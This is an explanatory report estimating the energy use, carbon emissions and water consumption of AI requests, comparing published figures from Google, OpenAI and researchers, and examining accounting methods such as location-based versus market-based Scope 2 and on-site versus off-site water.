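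The two results are compatible. Without reasoning, the model still wrote about 6,000 tokens per competition problem because it had to work through the steps anyway. The same model might answer an everyday question in a few hundred tokens, and hidden reasoning would then increase the output many times. Llopis-Garcia assumed his multiplier of 25 because he found no public source for one. It raises the energy of his chat exchange only 13-fold because the input stays the same length.

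That assumption could also explain much of the GPT-5 estimate. By Llopis-Garcia's figures for frontier-size models, a 1,000-token answer without reasoning uses less than 0.7 Wh. Writing 25 times as much text uses about 16 Wh, close to the Rhode Island average of 18.35 Wh. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much hidden text GPT-5 wrote during the test, so the match does not confirm the estimate. It does make 18 Wh plausible for a long answer with heavy reasoning, but that figure is a poor guide to the energy used by an ordinary message.

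The average energy per message depends on how often people use reasoning. About 5% of conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai used it in early 2025. In August of that year, Altman said that 24% of daily ChatGPT users on the paid Plus plan and 7% on the free plan used reasoning models. Under Llopis-Garcia's assumptions, the average message would use 1.6 times as much energy as one without reasoning if 5% of messages used reasoning, and almost four times as much if 24% did.

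Some systems improve their answers by generating several and choosing the most common one. In *Sample Count Is Not Enough*, Kashaniyan and Jannesari (2026) had two small models answer each school-level maths problem eight times. Accuracy rose from 81% to 90% for one model and from 51% to 70% for the other. Generating all eight answers together used only 1.6 to 2 times the energy of a single answer, while generating them one after another used 4.6 to 4.9 times the energy of the batch. Token counts were nearly the same both ways, so an energy estimate based on them would miss the difference. The measurements cover only the graphics chip.

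### How busy the machines were, and when

A server uses less energy per token when it handles more requests at once, because its power draw rises much less than its output. When Luo and colleagues raised the rate of chat requests to their server from one a second to sixteen, its power draw rose by 16%, from 1,185 to 1,375 watts, while its output almost quadrupled. The energy per token fell from 2.96 to 0.92 joules. In the maths tests, where the server handled one request at a time, it used about 30 joules per token, 32 times as much as at sixteen requests a second.

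Llopis-Garcia's range is narrower because he considers only settings that a provider might plausibly use. On average, those settings use 2.1 to 2.9 times as much energy per token as the best one, depending on the size class. *Position* (2026), an essay arguing for energy per token as a standard measure, finds a similar spread for models of about 65 billion parameters, from about 3.5 joules per token with ordinary settings to 1.1 for a design that compresses the model's working memory and allows larger batches. These values come from unrelated experiments, so the threefold range is only a rough guide.

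Energy figures go out of date quickly. The 33-fold fall that Google reported implies that its median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. An estimate of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, still widely quoted in 2025, dates from 2023 and, according to Elsworth and colleagues, assumed the older GPT-3.5 model on Nvidia's A100 chips. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o was a tenth of that. Newer models can also use more energy than older ones, because they often do more work even as efficiency gains reduce the energy needed for the same work. The Rhode Island lab estimated that GPT-5 used 8.6 times as much energy as GPT-4.

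### The figures on common terms

Llopis-Garcia compared his own estimates with published ones by dividing each published figure by his estimate for the same number of tokens. Google and Altman give no token counts, so he tried two lengths for each, his typical chat exchange and a short query. He compared GPT-4o with his mid-size class because of its price, and Oviedo and colleagues' estimate with his frontier class because it covers models above 200 billion parameters. He compared Google's and Altman's figures with both classes because nobody outside the companies knows which model size they refer to.

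| Published figure | Tokens in / out | Multiple of his mid-size energy | Multiple of his frontier-size energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o, 0.42 Wh | 100 / 300 | 7.23 | – |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 0.31 Wh | 500 / 300 | – | 1.05 |
| Google, median Gemini prompt, 0.24 Wh | 928 / 282 (assumed) | 2.43 | 0.65 |
| Google, median Gemini prompt, 0.24 Wh | 100 / 300 (assumed) | 4.13 | 1.11 |
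| Altman, average ChatGPT query, 0.34 Wh | 928 / 282 (assumed) | 3.45 | 0.93 |
| Altman, average ChatGPT query, 0.34 Wh | 100 / 300 (assumed) | 5.85 | 1.57 |

His frontier-size estimates agree fairly well with published figures, which are 0.65 to 1.57 times his. His mid-size estimates look too low, since every published figure is 2.4 to 7.2 times his. His method should produce low estimates because it assumes the most efficient server settings. When he instead averages all the settings that are fast enough for users, the published figures are 0.84 to 2.5 times his. He chose that average as the top of his range after making the comparison, so the better fit is not an independent test.

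Part of the mid-size gap may come from putting models in the wrong class. Llopis-Garcia concedes that GPT-4o's measured energy would place it at or above his frontier class. Using that class for comparison reduces the multiple from 7.2 to 1.9. Any company that has to guess a closed model's size from its price faces the same problem, and guessing too small a class could reduce accuracy more than any other choice in the calculation. There is no published figure to compare with Llopis-Garcia's small class.

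Agreement between figures can also be misleading, because some share a source. The default values in Bistline and colleagues' framework come from Google's study, as does Llopis-Garcia's allowance for idle machines. The framework starts from Google's 0.24 Wh but gives 0.62 Wh for the same chat exchange. According to Llopis-Garcia, it divides Google's figure over an assumed prompt of about 500 tokens, then adds energy for cooling and power distribution, which Google had already included.

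### Coding agents, long documents and video

A median chat request involves roughly a thousand tokens, but much business use involves far more. For an older model without reasoning, Epoch AI estimates that a 100,000-token input (about 200 pages) uses almost 40 Wh, as much as the highest estimate for GPT-5. Llopis-Garcia's weights give about 5 Wh for the same request on a mid-size model and 20 Wh on a frontier-size one. These estimates differ by a factor of up to seven, but even the lowest is about twenty times Google's median. Later questions about the same document can use much less energy if the provider has cached it.

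Coding agents read files, run commands and edit code, and each step is a new request that includes the session so far. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 42 sessions used almost a billion tokens, of which 94.8% were cached text that the model read again and 0.4% were the model's own output. In longer sessions, the cached text per request grew from an average of 70,000 tokens at the start to 372,000 at the end.

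The energy used for that re-reading is the largest open question in estimating agents' energy use. A typical request in these sessions had 804 new input tokens, 153,355 cached ones and 389 output tokens. EcoLogits, an open-source estimator that ignores input, gives 0.71 Wh for this request. Llopis-Garcia's weights give about 1.5 Wh for a mid-size model. Vartziotis and colleagues' model, which adds the energy of fetching the stored text from memory for every new token, gives 11.5 Wh. For the whole ten weeks, EcoLogits gives about 10 kWh and Vartziotis and colleagues' model about 250 kWh.

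None of these estimates is based on measured energy use for requests this long. Vartziotis and colleagues built on a model that its developers had checked only on requests with 500 input tokens, and Llopis-Garcia found no published measurement of a cached read. Even the lower total, 10 kilowatt-hours, equals the energy of about 42,000 median Gemini prompts, or 600 a day from one engineer. The higher total equals about a million prompts. Most of the energy in the higher total comes from context that builds up across unrelated tasks, and starting each task in a fresh session would cut that total by about 60%.

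Luo and colleagues measured an agent's energy use under conditions that no large provider would choose. Their 27-billion-parameter model worked through 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, one request at a time on a dedicated server. Each task used about 830 Wh. The graphics chips were almost idle while the agent ran commands and tests, but the rest of the server kept using power. The agent used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same server did when busy with chat.

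A provider would fill those gaps with other customers' requests. Dividing the energy per task by the energy per token implies that the agent wrote about 51,000 tokens per task, which would take 13 Wh at the busy server's rate. That figure is too low for an agent because the rate comes from ordinary chat conversations, which lack an agent's long context. The actual energy use per task on a commercial service is probably between 13 and 830 Wh, and nobody has published a measurement that narrows that range.

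Energy use also depends on the design of the agent. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared asking a model directly with using one agent, or two or four cooperating agents, on five software tasks. Measured energy generally rose with the number of agents. Failed attempts also use energy that figures per request or per token leave out. In *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026), an open model from Mistral with 24 billion parameters finished every goal but got only 76% of them right, so its energy per finished goal was about a quarter lower than its energy per correct one.

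There is much less evidence on video. The press investigation that Willison summarises put an image from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, an open image model, at 2,282 joules, or 0.6 Wh. It reported that a clip from CogVideoX, an open video model, took about 700 times as much energy as an image, which would mean hundreds of watt-hours. Llopis-Garcia leaves video out of his method because the benchmark he relies on does not measure it, so a company that generates video has no comparable factor to apply.

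## How does energy use become an emissions figure?

The accounting rules allow two carbon intensities for the same kilowatt-hour, one based on the local grid and one that accounts for the clean power the company has bought. The grid figure is almost four times the other at Google and 38 times at Microsoft. Servers, buildings and training add further emissions.

### One request counted both ways

GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines two methods for calculating emissions from purchased electricity. The location-based method uses the average emissions intensity of the grids where a company operates. The market-based method uses the company's purchasing decisions, such as a long-term contract with a wind farm or certificates bought separately from the power. Since 2015, the protocol has required every company to report a location-based figure, and also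 a market-based figure where contract information exists.

Elsworth and colleagues give both intensities for Google, along with a median energy use of 0.24 Wh per prompt. In 2024 the grids supplying Google's data centres averaged 345 g of CO2e per kilowatt-hour. Google subtracted 251 g for the carbon-free power it had bought, which left 94 g. The median prompt's electricity therefore caused 0.083 g of CO2e by the location-based method and 0.023 g by the market-based method.

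Google published only a market-based result, 0.03 g, which consists of the 0.023 g for electricity and 0.010 g for Scope 1 emissions and for making the accelerators, processors and memory. Dividing 0.03 g by 0.24 Wh gives 125 g per kilowatt-hour, but this includes Scope 1 and hardware emissions, so it is not the carbon intensity of Google's electricity. Rounding also lowers it, since the two parts add up to 0.033 g, or about 138 g per kilowatt-hour. Google's published result excludes training.

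Analysts who do not know where a provider processed a request often use a world average for emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity. The think tank Ember puts this average at 458 g for 2025, according to Al Jazeera's *Clean electricity meets all new demand, curbing fossil fuels, says Ember*.

| Intensity used | g CO2e per kWh | Electricity for 0.24 Wh, g | With 0.010 g added, g | Multiple of Google's total |
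|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, market-based, 2024 | 94 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 1.0 |
| Google, location-based, 2024 | 345 | 0.083 | 0.093 | 2.8 |
| World average, 2025 | 458 | 0.110 | 0.120 | 3.6 |

Other world averages would change the last row only slightly. The IEA gives 435 g for 2025 but counts only carbon dioxide, and Llopis-Garcia uses 483 g, Ember's value for 2023. With these values, the prompt's electricity emits between 0.104 and 0.116 g. Ember's figures include emissions from extracting and transporting fuel, so its figure for the United States is about 12% higher than the official one, which counts only emissions from power stations' chimneys.

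The choice of method also affects how fast Google appears to have improved. Energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Google applied the market-based intensity, which fell from 135 to 94 g, and so reports a 47-fold fall in electricity emissions per prompt. With the location-based intensity, which fell only from 366 to 345 g, the fall would have been about 35-fold.

### The effect on company totals

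In *Not greenwashing, but still…*, an opinion piece in Internet Policy Review, Le Goff (2025) recalculated the 2024 emissions of Microsoft and Google using location-based accounting for electricity. This raised Microsoft's total from 15.5 to 25.2 million tonnes and Google's from 15.2 to 23.4 million.

| Million tonnes CO2e, 2024 | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 2, market-based | 0.26 | 3.06 |
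| Scope 2, location-based | 9.96 | 11.28 |
| Scope 3 | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| Total with market-based Scope 2 | 15.5 | 15.2 |
| Total with location-based Scope 2 | 25.2 | 23.4 |

The lower totals already include Scope 3, although a reader could conclude otherwise because Le Goff describes the recalculation as replacing the Scope 2 figures and adding Scope 3. The whole gap between the totals comes from the method of counting Scope 2. Microsoft's total rises by 9.7 million tonnes, exactly the difference between its two Scope 2 figures, and Google's rises by 8.2 million for the same reason.

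Microsoft and Google use electricity from similar grids. Dividing their location-based emissions by their electricity use gives about 334 g per kilowatt-hour for Microsoft and 350 g for Google. The market-based figures are 9 g for Microsoft and 95 g for Google. A request that used 0.24 Wh would cause about 0.08 g of emissions at either company by the location-based method, but 0.002 g at Microsoft and 0.023 g at Google by the market-based method. The tenfold difference between the companies comes entirely from contracts. These figures are averages over all of each company's operations, of which AI is only a part.

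The two methods can also show opposite trends. Between 2020 and 2024, Microsoft's location-based Scope 2 emissions rose by 130% while its market-based ones fell by 43%. (Le Goff's table lists the fall as 56%, which is roughly the share that remained.) Clean-power contracts do not guarantee a falling market-based figure, though. Google's more than tripled over the same four years, despite a fall in the last year.

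### The case for each method

Under the location-based method, a provider that finances a new wind farm reports almost the same emissions as it would have otherwise. The market-based method gives providers a reason to finance clean power by lowering their reported emissions, but it can also reward purchases that change very little. If a company buys certificates from a hydropower dam that would have run anyway, its reported emissions fall without any reduction in actual emissions.

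The location-based method reflects the grid that a data centre draws power from. A provider can lower the figure only by using less electricity, moving to a cleaner grid or waiting for the grid to improve. Le Goff regards it as the more accurate method and argues that market-based figures obscure physical emissions. That criticism is right for a figure like Microsoft's 9 g, but he goes too far in calling the location-based totals the companies' actual emissions, because those totals rest on averages. In the data that Llopis-Garcia uses, the intensity is 304 g in the part of the US grid that serves Virginia and 472 g in the part that serves Iowa, and a national average hides that difference. He also cites cloud measurements in which the choice of region changed the emissions of one training job by a factor of 3.7 and the hour of the day changed them by up to 8%.

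Both methods divide up emissions that have already happened, so neither shows how much emissions rise because of an additional request or a new data centre. The GHG Protocol is developing separate rules for reporting the effects of a company's actions, and these figures would stay outside the inventory.

The location-based figure is more useful for comparing models or providers because it reflects energy use, not certificate purchases. A reader needs both the location-based and market-based figures to judge what a provider does about its electricity.

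### Matching clean power hour by hour

The sharpest criticism of the market-based method is that it lets companies match their clean-power purchases to their consumption over a whole year rather than hour by hour. Suppose a data centre uses one megawatt-hour every hour, and the company running it buys 24 megawatt-hours of solar power a day, all generated in eight hours of daylight. With annual matching, the company reports zero emissions from the data centre's electricity. With hourly matching, the solar power covers only eight hours of use, and the company has to count the other 16 megawatt-hours at a higher emissions rate.

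In October 2025 the GHG Protocol opened a public consultation on requiring hourly matching from large companies while letting smaller ones keep annual matching. Clean power would also have had to come from plants that could plausibly deliver it to the place of use. For electricity that no contract covers, companies would have used the *residual mix*, the average emissions intensity of power that nobody has claimed, or a fossil-fuel rate where no residual mix exists. The GHG Protocol's main reason for the change was accuracy.

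GHG Protocol received nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, 62% of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. Its summary reports low support for hourly matching, particularly among companies and industry groups and in the Americas and East and South-East Asia. Many respondents objected on principle, arguing that the market-based method describes what a company buys and so needs no physical link to what it uses. Others worried about the cost of data, software and audits. Many also expected stricter rules to drive companies out of the voluntary market for clean power and so weaken the method's effect on the grid.

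Supporters thought hourly matching would direct money to clean power at the hours and places that lack it. Some wanted to go further and allow claims only for newer projects. They also disliked the exemptions, which they thought would weaken the effect, so the compromise satisfied neither camp. Hourly matching has practical precedents, and some respondents pointed out that a growing number of markets already support it.

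For the location-based method, the proposal would also have required companies to use the most precise emissions intensity that is free, public and from a credible source. Respondents were divided, partly because the most detailed figure is not always the most accurate for a given site.

In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's Independent Standards Board asked its technical working group to develop several market-based reporting approaches, each reflecting a different theory of how purchases affect the grid. The GHG Protocol says it is exploring whether multiple approaches would best respond to the divided feedback. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported in July that a second consultation would follow later in the year and the new standard in 2027. The dispute was still open in October, when Worland's *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight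 You've Never Heard* (2026) said its outcome was expected to shape companies' energy purchases over the coming months and years.

Others have moved ahead of the protocol on hourly matching. According to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026), new rules from the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, will make major energy users disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour. *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026) describes how Google already tracks clean energy by the hour with more detailed certificates. If hourly matching became compulsory, providers that rely on annual matching could report higher emissions per request even if their electricity use stayed the same.

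### Servers and buildings

Llopis-Garcia starts from 3,972 kg of CO2e for making and transporting a server with eight accelerators. He assumes that it lasts five years and is busy 75% of the time. Running mid-size models, the server would generate about 1.2 trillion output tokens in that time, which works out to 3.3 g per million tokens. For the building, he adds 7.66 g per kilowatt-hour of server electricity, or 1.5 g per million tokens. The per-kilowatt-hour figure is derived from a study of Google's own chips.

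The electricity for the same million tokens causes 114 g of emissions on the 2023 world-average grid and 9 g in Sweden. Servers and buildings therefore account for about 4% of the footprint on the world-average grid and about 35% in Sweden.

Llopis-Garcia's server figure is rough. He chose 3,300 kg for manufacturing based on four footprints published by the server maker Dell, which range from 2,872 to 4,241 kg and do not name the accelerators inside. A four-year life would raise the hardware emissions assigned to each token by 25%, and a six-year life would lower them by 17%. Google's 0.010 g per prompt is about two to seven times what his frontier and mid-size values give for a typical chat exchange. Part of that gap may exist because Google's number includes Scope 1 emissions, but he accepts that his hardware figure is probably too low.

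### Spreading training over tokens

Llopis-Garcia divides training emissions by lifetime tokens, two totals that are hard to find for the same model. As stand-ins for his size classes, he uses the location-based training emissions that Meta has published for three sizes of its open model Llama 3.1: 420 tonnes for the small model, 2,040 for the mid-size one and 8,930 for the largest.

The only token count he found from any provider was OpenAI's October 2025 statement that its coding model GPT-5-Codex had served more than 40 trillion tokens in its first three weeks. That is about 1.9 trillion a day, or 695 trillion over an assumed life of 12 months. Dividing 2,040 tonnes by 695 trillion tokens gives 2.9 g per million tokens for a mid-size model. The figure for the largest model is 12.8 g.

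The method divides Meta's emissions by OpenAI's traffic. An open model with 405 billion parameters almost certainly serves far fewer tokens than GPT-5-Codex did at its launch, and if it served a tenth as many, emissions per token would be ten times as high. OpenAI also did not specify whether the 40 trillion tokens include input tokens. The assumed one-year life matters less, since six months would double the result and 18 months would cut it by a third.

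Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, propose a default of 100 g per million tokens for training, about 34 times Llopis-Garcia's value for mid-size models and eight times his value for frontier models. They put the default forward for comment, and no measurement shows whose values are closer to actual emissions. They also suggest that providers publish each token's share of training emissions as a finished ratio. Customers could use it directly in their calculations, and providers would not have to reveal their total training emissions or traffic, but outsiders could not check the ratio.

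The counting method also changes the figure for training. Bistline and colleagues cite Meta's documentation for Llama 3.3, which gives training emissions of 11,390 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method. The location-based figure equals the sum of the three Llama 3.1 figures, so it probably covers more than one model. With the market-based figure, each token's share of training emissions is zero however many tokens the model serves.

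### Counting all development

To estimate all development, including the final runs, Llopis-Garcia uses a different calculation that needs no token count. He takes the electricity that serves the tokens, leaves out idle machines, and multiplies it by the ratio of development energy to serving energy across a whole company or sector. He has three estimates of that ratio:

- 0.67, from a split of energy use that Google researchers published in 2022
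- 1.5, the value adopted by the Sustainable AI Group
- 2.5, from Epoch AI's reconstruction of OpenAI's spending in 2024

The table applies them to a million billed tokens from a mid-size model on the world-average grid. Because 85% of these are input tokens, which take less energy than output tokens, together they use only as much energy as about 302,000 output tokens.

| g CO2e per million billed tokens | Final runs only | Ratio 0.67 | Ratio 1.5 | Ratio 2.5 |
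|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving, including hardware and buildings | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.9 | 35.9 |
| Training or development | 2.9 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 78.3 |
| Total | 38.8 | 56.9 | 82.9 | 114.2 |
| Multiple of the first column | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

That gives the range of 1.5 to 2.9. The last three columns leave out the final runs because development already includes them.

The ratios are weak evidence about any single model. Epoch AI's ratio compares spending, and a dollar of research computing may not use as much electricity as a dollar of serving. All three also compare development and serving in the same period, so a provider that uses a lot of computing to develop its next model raises the figure for customers of the current one. The ratios probably assign small models too large a share of development energy, because most development computing goes into the largest models.

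Llopis-Garcia's figure of 2.9 g for final runs is low compared with the reconstructions he cites. At the middle ratio, it is about 6% of the 47 g for all development, whereas the share in those reconstructions is 9.6% to 22.6%. Those shares would give 4.5 to 10.6 g.

The middle ratio adds about 0.33 Wh of development electricity to the 0.24 Wh used to serve Google's median prompt. At Google's market-based intensity, this raises the prompt's total emissions from 0.033 to about 0.064 g. At the 2025 world average intensity, the total is about 0.27 g, eight times the total from Google's own method.

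## How much water does AI use consume, and why do the figures disagree?

A short text request consumes about a quarter of a millilitre of water, counting only the data centre's cooling system, or about one millilitre if power stations are included. Many published figures are far higher. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives a range of under 4 to more than 200 mL per query. A UN University report from June 2026 puts a text prompt at about 29 mL, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030*. The figures disagree partly because they assume different amounts of electricity, and estimated water use rises in proportion. The rest of the difference comes from which water they count, such as whether they include water used by power stations.

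### Google's five drops

The water calculation from the first section can be written with an off-site factor, the litres that power stations consume per kilowatt-hour:

water = computing electricity × WUE + computing electricity × PUE × off-site factor

The first term is the data centre's cooling water, and the second is the power stations' water.

Google's figure of 0.26 mL for the median Gemini text prompt, or about five drops, covers only the first term. Elsworth and colleagues use a WUE of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour (1.15 mL per Wh), the 2024 average for the data centres that run Google's language models. The prompt uses 0.24 Wh, but Google's formula subtracts the 0.02 Wh for cooling and power distribution before applying the WUE, and 0.22 × 1.15 gives 0.25 mL. Rounding in the published energy figures can explain the remaining 0.01 mL.

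The second term applies to the full 0.24 Wh. Li, Yang and colleagues use an average off-site factor of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour for the United States in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2023). At that rate, the power stations consume 0.75 mL, and the prompt's total rises to 1.01 mL, about 20 drops and four times Google's figure. This is only an approximation because Google also runs data centres in other countries.

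Sam Altman's figure for the average ChatGPT query, about 0.3 mL, almost certainly leaves out the water used by power stations too. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reviewed 31 studies, and its lowest off-site factor for the United States was 1.11 litres per kilowatt-hour. Even that factor would add 0.38 mL to a query that uses 0.34 Wh.

### Who answers for the power stations' water?

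Calma's *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, which The Verge published in August 2025, quotes two researchers who object to Google's estimate. Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, a co-author of Li and colleagues' study, accused Google of "hiding the critical information". Alex de Vries-Gao of VU Amsterdam, who runs the website Digiconomist, said the estimate showed only the "tip of the iceberg". Ren also objected that Google had called its result "orders of magnitude" lower than earlier estimates of up to 50 mL. The 50 mL figure comes from Li and colleagues' study and includes the water used by power stations.

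The objection to the comparison is the stronger of the two. Elsworth and colleagues say that they count cooling water, so the 0.26 mL is accurate for what it covers. The 50 mL figure also includes the water used to generate electricity, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. Li and colleagues' average for the United States is 16.9 mL per request, which is 65 times Google's published figure but only 17 times the 1.01 mL that includes both kinds of water.

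Google declined to answer most of The Verge's questions on the record. Its head of infrastructure and sustainability, Ben Townsend, later told Latitude Media that Google focuses its reporting on direct water use, "where we have operational control", and reduces its indirect use by buying carbon-free energy. Masley defended Google in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, because he thought The Verge's headline would reinforce a common belief that chatbots add significantly to a person's water footprint. He has a point about scale, since the missing water is less than a millilitre per prompt. But a fourfold omission matters to a company that sends millions of requests and cares about the total. Mukherjee (2026) repeated the complaint about the omission in November 2026, in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*.

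Townsend's point about clean energy resembles the case for market-based carbon accounting. A contract with a wind farm may lower the water use a company counts as its own, but the power stations near the data centre evaporate as much water as before unless the contract changes which plants run. Carbon-free power can also need a lot of water. According to Latitude Media, nuclear and coal plants need the most water for cooling, gas plants less, and wind and solar almost none.

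Meta is the only one of the four largest data-centre companies to publish its off-site water use. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* reports that De Vries-Gao used Meta's 2025 disclosures to calculate that its off-site use was roughly 24 times the water used at its data centres. He warned that nobody knows whether this ratio is typical, because the other companies publish nothing comparable. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated a ratio of 12 for all US data centres in 2023.

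For Google's prompt, the ratio of water consumed at power stations to water consumed on site is only about three. The difference from Meta comes mostly from the water used on site. Li and colleagues calculate that the power stations supplying Meta consumed 3.7 litres per kilowatt-hour in 2023, close to the US average. If the ratio was 24, Meta's data centres consumed only about 0.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, roughly an eighth of Google's rate. A high ratio can therefore mean that a company uses very little water for cooling. Multiplying Google's 0.26 mL by 24 would give about 6 mL, far more than generating the prompt's electricity could plausibly consume.

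Whether companies should be held accountable for off-site water use is a separate question. Peter Gleick, co-founder of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, told Axios that doing so was "probably not totally fair", but he called the question legitimate and thought that asking it would speed up the move to renewable power that needs little water. One argument for accountability is that companies already report emissions from power stations they do not own, under Scope 2. Another reason to count off-site water is that a provider that switches from evaporating water to electric cooling moves some of its water use to power stations, so only the total of on-site and off-site use shows whether it saved any.

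Amazon says it tracks its indirect water use but will not publish the data until the industry has a reporting standard, because the results vary so much with the assumptions. The results do vary with the assumptions, though this is also a convenient reason for Amazon not to publish.

### Withdrawal, consumption and reservoirs

*Withdrawal* is all the water a facility takes from a source, and *consumption* is the part it does not return, mostly because the water evaporates. The difference is largest at power stations, many of which pass river water through once and return most of it. Li and colleagues give US averages of 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kilowatt-hour.

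The same study projects that AI worldwide will withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 but consume only 0.38 to 0.60 billion. News reports often use the larger range. Space Daily's *We tend to think of AI as a software problem* (2026), for example, compared it with half of the United Kingdom's annual withdrawals, which is a valid comparison because both figures are withdrawals. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (De Vries-Gao, 2025) estimates AI's water footprint in 2025 at 312.5 to 764.6 billion litres, or 0.31 to 0.76 billion cubic metres. This is of the same order as Li and colleagues' consumption figure and about a tenth of their withdrawal figure.

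Some estimates do not make clear whether they count water withdrawn or water consumed. The investor group Ceres estimated that data centres in seven US states used about 3.4 trillion gallons of fresh water for electricity in 2024. Berkeley Lab's ratio implies that data centres across the whole country consumed about 0.2 trillion gallons for electricity in 2023. The size of the gap suggests that the Ceres figure consists mainly of withdrawals.

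For a data centre's own water, consumption is a more informative measure than withdrawal. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that US data centres evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with 12% for other customers of public water systems. In their baseline projection for 2030, data centres account for 0.6% to 1.1% of withdrawals from those systems but 4% to 7% of consumption.

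Hydropower causes the widest disagreement in off-site factors because analysts differ on how much of a reservoir's evaporation to assign to electricity. They can count all the evaporation (gross) or subtract what the land lost before the dam existed (net). They can also assign the whole amount to electricity or share it with irrigation, flood control and recreation. One US source that Masanet cites gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour for gross evaporation assigned entirely to electricity, and 4.32 litres for net evaporation shared equally among the reservoir's uses.

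Li and colleagues took their off-site water factors from the World Resources Institute, which counts gross evaporation from reservoirs and assigns all of it to electricity, so their estimates are high for grids with many dams. Some withdrawal figures even include the water that flows through a dam's turbines, although it continues downstream. Including it raises the US average from 43.8 to 386 litres per kilowatt-hour.

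The table applies these conventions to Google's median prompt, with the same electricity use in every row. The withdrawal rows are based on Google's statement that it consumes 80% of the water it withdraws.

| What the count includes | On site, mL | Off site, mL | Total, mL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water consumed, as Google reports | 0.26 | – | 0.26 |
| The same plus power stations, without hydropower (1.11 L/kWh) | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
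| The same plus power stations, World Resources Institute factor (3.14) | 0.26 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| The same plus power stations, Berkeley Lab factor (4.35) | 0.26 | 1.04 | 1.30 |
| The same plus power stations, highest US factor in Masanet's review (7.6) | 0.26 | 1.82 | 2.08 |
| Water withdrawn, without turbine water (43.8) | 0.33 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| Water withdrawn, with turbine water (386) | 0.33 | 92.7 | 93.0 |

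National totals vary for the same reasons. Masanet combined the lowest assumptions he found in US studies, then the highest, and got estimates of water consumption for 2030 that differed 24-fold. Forecasts of electricity demand accounted for a factor of two, and assumptions about WUE, PUE and off-site water accounted for the remaining factor of nearly twelve. Some of those inputs are very old. One projection for 2030 uses an off-site water factor based on data from 1995 to 2000.

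Water usage effectiveness (WUE) has several definitions. One counts all the water a site takes in, another subtracts water that leaves for reuse, and a third adds the water used by the power stations that supply the site. Adding off-site water to a figure of the third kind counts the power stations' water twice.

Using the wrong operator's WUE is an easier mistake to make. *Agentic AI Sustainability Assessment for Supply Chain Document Insights* (2025) covers Tesisquare, a software company that used a Gemini model on Google's cloud to process business documents. Its estimate of 0.09 to 0.15 mL of water per document is based on 0.50 Wh of energy and a WUE of 0.18 to 0.30 litres per kilowatt-hour. With Google's own WUE of 1.15, the cooling water alone would be about 0.6 mL. Adding off-site water at the US average brings the total to about 2.1 mL, at least 14 times the published result.

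### Where and when the water goes

A litre matters more in a desert than beside a large river, so some analysts weight each litre by local scarcity. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026) multiplies on-site water by a stress score for the data centre's county. For off-site water, it uses the average stress at the power plants that supply the site, weighted by how much each generates. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) cites earlier work in which the western and south-western United States had about 20% of the country's servers but around 70% of the industry's scarcity-weighted water footprint.

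Li and colleagues' results by location show why volume alone can mislead. Their request consumes 47.5 mL of water in Washington state and 29.9 mL in Arizona. But 43.7 mL of the Washington figure is consumed off-site, probably mostly through evaporation from reservoirs, since dams supply much of the state's power. Arizona is in a long-term drought, and 6.5 mL of its figure evaporates at the data centre.

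Annual averages also don't show how much water cooling needs on the hottest days. Han and colleagues report that a data centre's peak daily use is often six times its average and sometimes more than ten times. A large site with evaporative cooling can need more than a million gallons on a summer day, and some planned sites could need as much as eight million. The local water system has to build enough capacity for that day, even if the site's annual WUE is modest.

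A site can avoid most of this water use with dry coolers, which blow outside air over closed pipes. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes AI workloads in a data centre that evaporates no water on site, so all its water consumption occurs at power stations. Dry cooling usually uses more electricity, however. Han and colleagues cite a large technology company's new campuses in Louisiana, where evaporative cooling reduces electricity demand by 25% to 35% at the summer peak compared with dry cooling.

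Li and colleagues warn that the extra electricity used for dry cooling could increase the total strain on water. A site with Google's WUE of 1.15 and PUE of 1.09 would save 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing by switching to dry cooling. At the US grid average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour off site, extra water use at power stations would cancel that saving only if the PUE rose to about 1.46. With the highest off-site factor, 7.6, a PUE of 1.24 would be enough. Emissions would rise in either case because the site would use more electricity.

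Google says it will use air cooling for normal operations at all new data centres in places with high water stress, which prioritises saving local water over saving electricity. Newer hardware may reduce this trade-off. Masanet expects that AI servers designed for liquid coolant at 45°C or more could use dry coolers in many climates while keeping both WUE and PUE low.

### A bottle of water per query

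The comparison to a bottle of water comes from Li and colleagues, who estimated that GPT-3 consumed 500 mL for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length responses, or between a fiftieth and a tenth of a bottle each. In June 2026, Space Daily reported a larger version of the claim, that a single 100-word email written with ChatGPT needs about a bottle.

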